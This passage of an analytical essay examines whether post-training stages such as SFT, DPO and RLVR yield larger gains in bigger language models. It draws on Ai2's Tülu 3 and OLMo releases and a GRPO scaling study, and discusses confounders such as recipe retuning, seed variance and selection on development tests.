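On 238 textbook summaries, OLMo 2 7B had a *d′* of −0.12 before post-training, −0.50 after SFT, −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 after RLVR. The model ranked 47% of pairs correctly (AUC) before post-training and 36% after SFT, with little change in later stages. Olmo 3 7B showed a similar pattern on newspaper texts. Its *d′* fell from 0.60 to 0.08 after SFT in the Think line, and to −0.28 after SFT in the Instruct line, which combines the Think and Instruct rounds of SFT. On short chat messages, however, the Instruct model's *d′* fell at the DPO stage, from −0.09 to −0.30.

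For a behaviour like this, most DPO gains would be near zero, so comparing SFT gains across model sizes would be more informative.

Laubrock also asked the models whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. OLMo 2 7B answered these poorly before post-training and much better after SFT, while the Olmo 3 7B base model already answered them perfectly. Two models of the same size can therefore gain very different amounts from the same post-training stage because their pretraining differed.

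A small amount of data can also reverse the direction of an effect. Laubrock finetuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 conversations from Ai2's SFT mix, with or without 1,994 additional judgments about who had written news articles (9% of the training examples). With correct labels, these judgments improved the model's answers on newspaper texts and textbook summaries but made it rank the chat messages the wrong way round. The Persona IF pairs that Ai2 used at 8B but not at 70B were a similar share of the 8B Tülu 3 preference mix, at 7%. A difference that small between two models' training data could plausibly produce a false trend with model size in a related skill.

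The authorship results come from a single author, and outsiders can't fully reproduce them because the texts are confidential or under copyright. The statements about cities and the code for that test are public.

### One reinforcement learning recipe at seven sizes

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models at 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B on more than 50,000 maths problems. They started from both the base models and Alibaba's finished chat models. The recipe was the same at every size, with the same problems in the same order, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, batches of 512 and a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. Correct answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The researchers ran each configuration three times and tested the models on 500 problems held out of training.

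They describe the results with two equations. If *L* is the share of test problems that a model of size *N* gets wrong, and *X* is the amount of training, measured in either examples or computation, then

$$\log L(N, X) = -k(N) \log X + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}.$$

Here *k* is the learning efficiency. If *k* were 0.1, ten times as much training would multiply the error rate by 10⁻⁰·¹, or 0.79, removing about a fifth of the errors. In the second equation, *k* rises with model size towards a maximum, $K_{\max}$. A model with $N_0$ parameters has half the maximum efficiency, and a model with $3N_0$ parameters has three quarters of it.

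Larger models learned more from each example. After the same number of problems, they had lower error rates, and their error rates also fell proportionally faster. They generally did better for the same amount of computation too, except that the 32B model was ahead of the 72B at first. Each update takes roughly 2.25 times as much computation at 72B, so the 32B model could make more of them. The larger models also reached better final scores, although they had started with better ones.

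This doesn't mean that larger models gained more points. By the first equation, increasing training from $X_1$ to $X_2$ reduces the error rate by

$$L_1\left[1 - (X_2/X_1)^{-k}\right],$$

where $L_1$ is the error rate at $X_1$. Suppose that a small model gets 90% of problems wrong and has a *k* of 0.05, while a large one gets 60% wrong and has a *k* of 0.08. Ten times as much training would then gain the small model 9.8 points and the large one 10.1. The large model is 60% more efficient but gains almost the same number of points, because it has fewer errors left to remove. The efficiency measured by Tan and colleagues is closer to the share of errors removed than to the stage gains in points that Ai2's tables imply.

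The study supports the general direction of Ai2's claim that RLVR helped most at 405B, but it doesn't predict the jump from 70B to 405B. In the equation for *k*, that increase in size could raise efficiency by a factor of at most 5.8, and only if efficiency were still growing in proportion to size. If $N_0$ were 32 billion, the factor would be only 1.35. Yet the MATH gain was more than ten times as large at 405B as at 70B. The differences in training and starting checkpoints discussed earlier are more likely to explain a jump of that size. (The largest model in the study has 72 billion parameters, so applying the equation to 405B is an extrapolation.)

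The results also make it less likely that the small RLVR gain of the 70B Tülu 3 model reflects a limit on what large models can learn. Tan and colleagues trained their 72B model with a learning rate ten times the one Ai2 used at 70B, and it kept improving. The higher rate might not have worked for Ai2, because the algorithms and starting checkpoints differed and Ai2's own attempt to raise the rate had lowered the average score. But the results show that a model of about that size can learn a lot from verifiable rewards.

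### How far the fitted relation reaches

Tan and colleagues fitted the relation on models up to 32B and used it to predict the learning efficiency at 72B. The prediction was close to the measured value, which is a stronger test than fitting all seven sizes at once. However, the equations include a formula for *k* but none for *E*, which sets the overall level of the error rate, so predicting how fast the 72B model improves is easier than predicting its score from size alone.

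The flattening beyond 32B is less certain, because 72B is the only larger size tested. Using the same learning rate at every size removes one source of bias, but it could also have produced the flattening, since a rate that suits a 7B model may be too high or too low at 72B. In Ai2's DPO experiments at 70B, the choice of learning rate changed the average score by up to 3 points.

The order of the problems raises a similar issue. Tan and colleagues sorted them from easy to hard by how often Qwen2.5 7B solved them. A 72B model presumably solves many of the early problems on every attempt, and a 0.5B model fails many of the late ones on every attempt. Neither case gives GRPO a training signal. The measured efficiency of each size therefore depends partly on when the model trained on problems of suitable difficulty. Sorting the problems separately for each size would be a useful check, though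 the models would no longer see identical training data.

Training on maths improved scores on other maths tests, from GSM8K to AIME, but hardly helped with programming or science questions. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles. This is one of the few signs here that RL's side effects can be more harmful in larger models, but the test has only 200 puzzles. Ai2's recipes usually mix maths with other tasks, which may reduce such losses.

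Tan and colleagues found that, when the total amount of training was held constant, using each problem up to 25 times gave about the same test error as using more problems fewer times. At 100 repetitions, the model began to overfit. Ai2's repeated use of a few thousand MATH problems therefore probably did no serious harm in itself.

### From Qwen to Llama

A relation found in Qwen models may not hold for Llama or OLMo, because RL builds on what the base model learned in pretraining. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama 3 chat models at 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B, using the same GRPO settings. The same equations accounted for more than 99% of the variation in these results (R² above 0.99). They conclude that the optimisation process, rather than the architecture, determines how RL scales.

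The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. Two model families can follow the same kind of curve with quite different constants, which determine how much a given model gains. A flexible curve with a separate level for each size can also fit smooth training results well without explaining why they improve. The 70B Llama model finished at about 50% on the held-out problems and the 72B Qwen model at about 59%, though some of that gap may have existed before RL.

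The Llama results are still the closest controlled comparison for Tülu 3, whose 8B and 70B versions use the same Llama 3.1 base models. They suggest that the same RL training should remove a greater share of the larger model's errors. In Tülu 3, however, RLVR removed about 3% of the remaining MATH errors at 8B and 2% at 70B, though the two experiments started from different checkpoints. The Llama results are less comparable to OLMo, whose pretraining data differ from Llama's.

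All of these runs rewarded correct answers, so they can't show how much of the improvement depended on the rewards being correct. Some of the improvement could come from the model learning to finish within the token limit or to format its answer as expected. Training the same models with random rewards would help separate these effects. If scores rose almost as much as with correct rewards, most of the gain would come from abilities or habits the base model already had. Repeating that test on Qwen, Llama and OLMo at two or more sizes would show whether the base model's contribution changes with size or mainly with the model family.

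## What a documented pipeline can show about scale

Saying that a training stage "works better at scale" can mean that the gain from that stage differed between particular released models, that it differed because of their size, or that it will keep changing in the same direction in larger models. Each claim is harder to establish than the one before, and Ai2's published scores alone can establish only the first.

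### Three claims about scale

To show that a training stage helped one released model more than another, a reader needs each model's scores before and after the stage and an estimate of their error. The claim is about these particular checkpoints, so variation between training runs doesn't affect it, and the main source of error is the choice of test questions. In Tülu 3, RLVR's gains on MATH clearly differed between the 405B and 70B models. The 405B model gained 7.4 points and the 70B model gained 0.7, and the difference is almost five times its standard error, even when all four scores are treated as independent.

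Showing that size caused a difference requires several training runs at each size, and the models must not differ in other ways that could explain the result. The second condition is hard to meet even before post-training. Walsh and colleagues made the OLMo 2 13B model wider and deeper than the 7B. For the 32B, they kept the width of the 13B, increased the number of layers from 40 to 64 and switched to a more efficient form of attention. They also raised the peak learning rate in pretraining from 3 × 10⁻⁴ at 7B to 9 × 10⁻⁴ at 13B, then lowered it to 6 × 10⁻⁴ at 32B. When DPO improves scores more at 32B than at 13B, the cause could be depth or pretraining settings rather than the number of parameters.

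Pretraining can affect a model's performance as much as a large difference in size. Lambert and colleagues ran the Tülu 3 SFT stage on several base models, including a 7B Qwen model with additional maths pretraining. The Qwen model scored 56.4 on MATH, compared with 31.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and 53.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. These scores were measured after SFT and don't show how much it added, but a model's starting level affects how much later stages can add.

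A claim about still larger models needs a curve fitted to several sizes, and preferably a correct prediction for a size left out of the fit. Tan and colleagues made such a prediction for their 72B model in their controlled experiments. The Tülu 3 results show how badly a forecast can go wrong with only two sizes. A straight line through the 8B and 70B gains on MATH, plotted against the logarithm of model size, gives these predictions for 405B:

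| MATH stage gain | 8B | 70B | 405B, predicted | 405B, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +10.5 | +8.6 | +7.1 | −3.5 |
| RLVR | +1.7 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +7.4 |

Both predictions are wrong by more than 7 points, in opposite directions. The two errors partly count the same miss twice, because RLVR recovered what DPO had lost. Adding a third model size wouldn't guarantee a good forecast. In OLMo 2, a line fitted to DPO's average gains at 1B, 7B and 13B predicts a gain of less than 6 points at 32B, but the actual gain was 7.1. The direction of a forecast can also depend on the unit. Tülu 2's AlpacaEval gains shrank with model size when measured in points but grew when measured in log-odds.

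Researchers also use "scale" in a weaker sense. Ivison and colleagues were surprised that DPO settings from a 7B model "scale", meaning that training was stable and improved performance at all three sizes. They could show this with a positive result at each size, without comparing the gains, so their statement is not evidence that DPO helps larger models more.

### Separating size from recipe

Let $G(N, r)$ be the stage gain of a model with *N* parameters trained with recipe *r*. Suppose a developer trains a small model of size $N_S$ with recipe $r_S$ and a large one of size $N_L$ with recipe $r_L$. The published difference in gains is then

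$$G(N_L, r_L) - G(N_S, r_S) = \underbrace{G(N_L, r_S) - G(N_S, r_S)}_{\text{size}} + \underbrace{G(N_L, r_L) - G(N_L, r_S)}_{\text{recipe}}.$$

If the recipe is the same at both sizes, the recipe term is zero and the difference in gain is the effect of size. If the developer retunes the recipe, the published scores give only the sum of the two terms. Separating them requires measuring $G(N_L, r_S)$, the large model's gain when trained with the small model's recipe.

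DPO in Tülu 3 illustrates how a small difference between model sizes could combine two large, opposing effects. DPO raised the average over twelve tests by 4.1 points at 8B and 3.6 at 70B, so the gain was 0.5 points smaller at 70B. When Ai2 tested learning rates at 70B, training with the 8B model's rate gave a score 3.2 points lower than training with the rate Ai2 chose. If the same gap held for the released model, the −0.5 difference would be the sum of −3.7 from model size and +3.2 from the change in recipe. These figures are only an illustration, because the test started from an older SFT checkpoint and other parts of the recipe also changed.

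The split also depends on which recipe is the baseline. The formula measures the effect of size with the small model's recipe, but it could equally use the large model's. If each recipe works best at its own size, using either one for both models puts one of them at a disadvantage. The two calculations then give different effects of size, neither of which is the true effect.

This is the best argument for retuning. A fixed recipe looks neutral, but someone has to choose it, usually on a small model where experiments are cheap. A comparison with that recipe at every size partly measures how well settings for small models carry over to large ones. Most people who train a 70B model have no reason to use settings that suit an 8B. They want to know how much the stage can add when someone does it well, which is

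$$G^*(N) = \max_r G(N, r).$$

Comparing $G^*$ across model sizes is reasonable, and the different learning rates don't make that comparison unfair, because each model can use a rate suited to its size.

Training can differ even when the documented settings are the same. Lambert and colleagues traced a gap between models trained with different software mainly to the way the code averaged the loss. Suppose one example has 100 tokens and another has 900. If a single chip processes both together and averages over all tokens, each token has a weight of 1/1,000. If the chip processes them one at a time and then averages the two results, each token in the short example has a weight of 1/200 and each token in the long one has a weight of 1/1,800. Splitting the examples between chips has the same effect. Larger models usually need more chips and smaller portions of data on each, so the same listed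 settings can give long examples less influence at larger sizes. Ai2 avoided this in Tülu 3's SFT stage by summing the loss instead of averaging it.

### Unequal tuning

Comparing the best recipes across model sizes assumes that the developer came about equally close to the best possible recipe at each size. Ai2 did not have the budget to do this in Tülu 3, where it tuned the 70B model less than the 8B model, and the 405B model least.

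Published trials give a rough estimate of how much a developer gains by trying several data mixes. Lambert and colleagues list thirteen 8B preference mixes built around the same prompts from the SFT stage. The resulting models had average scores between 60.84 and 62.27, with a mean of 61.43. A developer who tried one of these mixes at random would therefore score, on average, 0.84 points below one who tried all thirteen and kept the best. Some of that gap is luck that wouldn't recur in a new run. The 0.84 is neither an upper nor a lower limit, because tuning learning rates, batch sizes and other settings could add to the gain, and a developer choosing a single recipe would rely on experience rather than chance.

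In symbols, the published gain is roughly

$$G_{\text{published}}(N) = G^*(N) - \text{shortfall}(N) + \text{luck}(N),$$

where the shortfall is what better tuning would have added, and the luck is what the winning run owes to chance. Less tuning makes the shortfall larger and the luck smaller, so both terms bias the published gains against the larger models.

Uneven tuning is a serious alternative explanation when a gain shrinks with size, as DPO's average gain does in Tülu 3, but it can't explain a gain that grows even though the larger model was tuned less. This strengthens the evidence from DPO's larger average gain at 32B in the Olmo 3 Instruct line, since Ai2 developed that recipe mostly on models of 7B or smaller. The argument doesn't apply to OLMo 2, because Ai2 ran a separate tuning search for its 32B model.

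### What changed with size in each release

The table covers the DPO and RLVR stages. "Changed" means Ai2 used different values at different sizes or made the choice separately for each size.

| Release | Data | Algorithm | Learning rate | Checkpoint choice | Test settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 | same | same | same | same | same |
| Tülu 3 | changed | same | changed | changed | changed |
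| OLMo 2 | changed | changed | changed | changed | same |
| Olmo 3 | changed | same | changed | changed | same |

Only Tülu 2 comes close to isolating the effect of size, and it has no RLVR stage. Its SFT learning rate changed at 70B, and Ai2 trained one DPO model per size. It is also the release where a recipe borrowed from a 7B model is most likely to have limited the performance of the 70B model.

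In the three later releases, data, learning rate and checkpoint choice all changed along with model size. Pooling the releases in a statistical model wouldn't separate the effects of these factors, because the base models and tests also differ between releases, and about a dozen model sizes are too few to estimate so many effects.

The same setting can still have different effects on small and large models. For example, Ai2 used PPO for every Tülu 3 model but paired the 405B model with a value model of only 8B parameters.

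### Variation between training runs

Ai2 measured the effect of random seeds only for supervised finetuning in Tülu 3. Average scores ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 at 8B, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points, and from 70.0 to 72.6 at 70B, with a standard deviation of 1.33 points. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is 0.08 to 0.4 points at 8B and 0.7 to 8.4 points at 70B. These intervals don't overlap, so training may be less predictable at 70B, but a result from three runs depends heavily on the assumption of normality.

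The best SFT run, from which Ai2 started DPO, scored 0.2 points above the mean of the SFT runs at 8B and 1.1 points above it at 70B. How this affects the DPO gains depends on whether the advantage lasts through DPO. If DPO brings every SFT run to about the same final score, an average run would gain 4.3 points at 8B and 4.7 at 70B, instead of the published 4.1 and 3.6, and the larger model would gain more. If the full advantage lasts, the published gains would also hold for an average run. Running DPO from the other SFT checkpoints would show which case is closer to the truth.

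Averaging the weights of several runs might make the starting point depend less on luck. Lambert and colleagues averaged pairs of SFT runs, and the best combination scored 60.2 at 8B and 72.5 at 70B. They kept the best single runs because those scored nearly the same.

For DPO and RLVR, Ai2 released one finished run per size and gave no comparable figures for different seeds, so we don't know whether results from these stages vary as much as those from SFT. They may vary less, because DPO and RLVR change the model less. But if DPO at 70B also had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the 0.5-point difference between the 8B and 70B gains would be well within the variation between seeds. Reducing the standard error of the 70B gain to 0.5 points would take about seven runs.

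Walsh and colleagues' search for OLMo 2 7B SFT settings provides a little evidence on seeds at another size. Three of the six trials they list have the same listed settings but averaged 49.59, 49.74 and 49.97, presumably because their seeds differed. A trial with a lower learning rate and one more pass over the data averaged 49.76, within that range. With this much noise, a search can rule out poor settings but can't reliably rank good ones.

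### Selection on the development tests

Ai2 used the development tests to choose its data, settings and some of its checkpoints, which can inflate the gains on those tests. The 8B and 70B Tülu 3 models' results on unseen tests help show how large this inflation is. For each skill, the table gives the combined gain from DPO and RLVR on a development test and an unseen test.

| Gain from SFT to final model | 8B, development | 8B, unseen | 70B, development | 70B, unseen |
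|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU; GPQA) | +2.3 | +3.8 | +4.2 | +4.7 |
| Reasoning (BigBenchHard; AGIEval) | −1.9 | +3.1 | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH; DeepMind Mathematics) | +12.2 | +3.1 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
| Programming (HumanEval; BigCodeBench) | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.5 | +9.4 |
| Instructions (IFEval; IFEval-OOD) | +9.6 | +6.7 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Average | +4.0 | +2.5 | +2.7 | +3.4 |

The gain on the development test exceeds the gain on the unseen test by far more in mathematics than in any other skill. DPO and RLVR added 9.3 points to the 70B model's score on MATH but almost nothing to its score on DeepMind Mathematics. SFT on maths problems improved scores on DeepMind Mathematics about as much as on MATH. When Lambert and colleagues removed the maths data from the 8B model's SFT mix, its score fell by 9.0 points on DeepMind Mathematics and by 8.0 on MATH.

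Three things could explain this. Ai2 selected on MATH, RLVR trained on problems from the MATH training set, and the habit of writing in LaTeX helps on MATH but lowers scores on DeepMind Mathematics. The published scores can't separate these explanations, but they show that the MATH gain overstates the gain in general mathematical ability at both sizes.

The comparison between sizes is more reliable than the gains themselves. On both tests, the 70B model gained about 3 points less than the 8B. The MATH gain exceeded the DeepMind gain by 9.1 points at 8B and 9.2 at 70B, so whatever inflated the MATH scores seems to have added about the same amount at both sizes, and subtracting one size's gain from the other's cancels it out. This gives some support to comparing stage gains across sizes, although such close agreement is probably partly luck.

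In knowledge, programming and instruction following, the two tests also agree on which model gained more. They disagree in reasoning, where the 70B model gained more on the development test and the 8B model gained more on the unseen one. As with DPO alone, the averages differ on which model gained more only because of programming. Without it, the 8B model gained an average of 5.6 points against the 70B model's 3.5 on the development tests, and 4.2 against 1.9 on the unseen ones.

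Selection doesn't always cancel out. Another experiment at 8B removed the synthetic "persona" datasets from the SFT mix, including one built around the 25 kinds of constraint in IFEval. The IFEval score fell by 19.2 points, but the score on IFEval-OOD, which has other constraints, rose by 0.4. Data of this kind can therefore produce a large gain on a development test with no sign of a wider improvement. If a developer used it at only one size, IFEval scores could differ between sizes by up to 19 points because of the data alone. Ai2 added persona preference pairs for instruction following at 8B but not at 70B, although the 8B model also improved on the unseen constraints.

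Developers can hold back part of a test as a precaution. Walsh and colleagues looked at only 200 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions when they chose data for the last phase of OLMo 2's pretraining. A developer who did the same in post-training could compare a training stage's gain on the questions used for tuning with its gain on the rest. Both sets come from the same test, so differences in format couldn't explain a gap between the two gains.

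### What documentation adds

Meta also released chat models at 8B, 70B and 405B, built on the same base models as Tülu 3. In Lambert and colleagues' tests, they score 42.5, 56.4 and 66.6 on MATH, while the finished Tülu 3 models score 43.7, 63.0 and 67.3. The gap is about one point at 8B and 405B, and 6.6 points at 70B. But outsiders don't have a checkpoint from each stage of Meta's training, so they can't calculate how much each stage improved the scores. They also can't check whether Meta used different training data for different model sizes.

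Readers can identify confounders in comparisons of Ai2's models, meaning differences other than size that might explain an apparent effect of size, and can sometimes check them. For example, a larger model might memorise leaked test answers more easily, which would look like an effect of size. Lambert and colleagues searched their training prompts for long overlaps with test questions and removed the matches, which made up 11.3% of one maths dataset. Because the prompts are public, anyone can repeat the search with stricter rules. For OLMo, they can also search the pretraining data.

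Public checkpoints also make it possible to resolve contradictions in the published results. The Tülu 3 paper has two sets of BigBenchHard scores for the same models:

| BigBenchHard | 8B, SFT → DPO | DPO gain | 70B, SFT → DPO | DPO gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with other models | 69.7 → 68.7 | −1.0 | 82.6 → 84.8 | +2.2 |
| Comparison with unseen tests | 67.9 → 65.8 | −2.1 | 82.7 → 81.8 | −0.9 |

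One set of scores suggests that DPO improved the 70B model's reasoning, and the other suggests that DPO harmed it. In both, the change was more favourable at 70B than at 8B, by 3.2 points in one and 1.2 in the other. The 8B model's MMLU score after SFT also appears as both 65.9 and 62.1. Anyone can run the four checkpoints through Ai2's evaluation software with one set of settings, whereas with a closed model, a reader could only choose which table to trust.

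Lambert and colleagues also report methods that failed. They tried a version of DPO in which the model being trained writes both answers in each pair, and found little or no improvement on GSM8K and a decline on MATH. Such reports give readers some idea of how many attempts preceded a released model, although the paper doesn't give a full count for each size.

Knowing that the learning rate and the preference data both changed between 8B and 70B doesn't remove these confounders or show how much each contributed. That takes new training runs, which Ai2's public data and code make possible. For DPO in Tülu 3, the runs needed are the 8B model with the 70B recipe and the 70B model with the 8B recipe. Based on Ai2's training times, one run of each would together take about 1,100 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what the final 405B RLVR run used. Running all four combinations of model size and recipe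 seven times each, enough to average out much of the variation between seeds, would take about 17,000 GPU-hours, nearly all of them at 70B.
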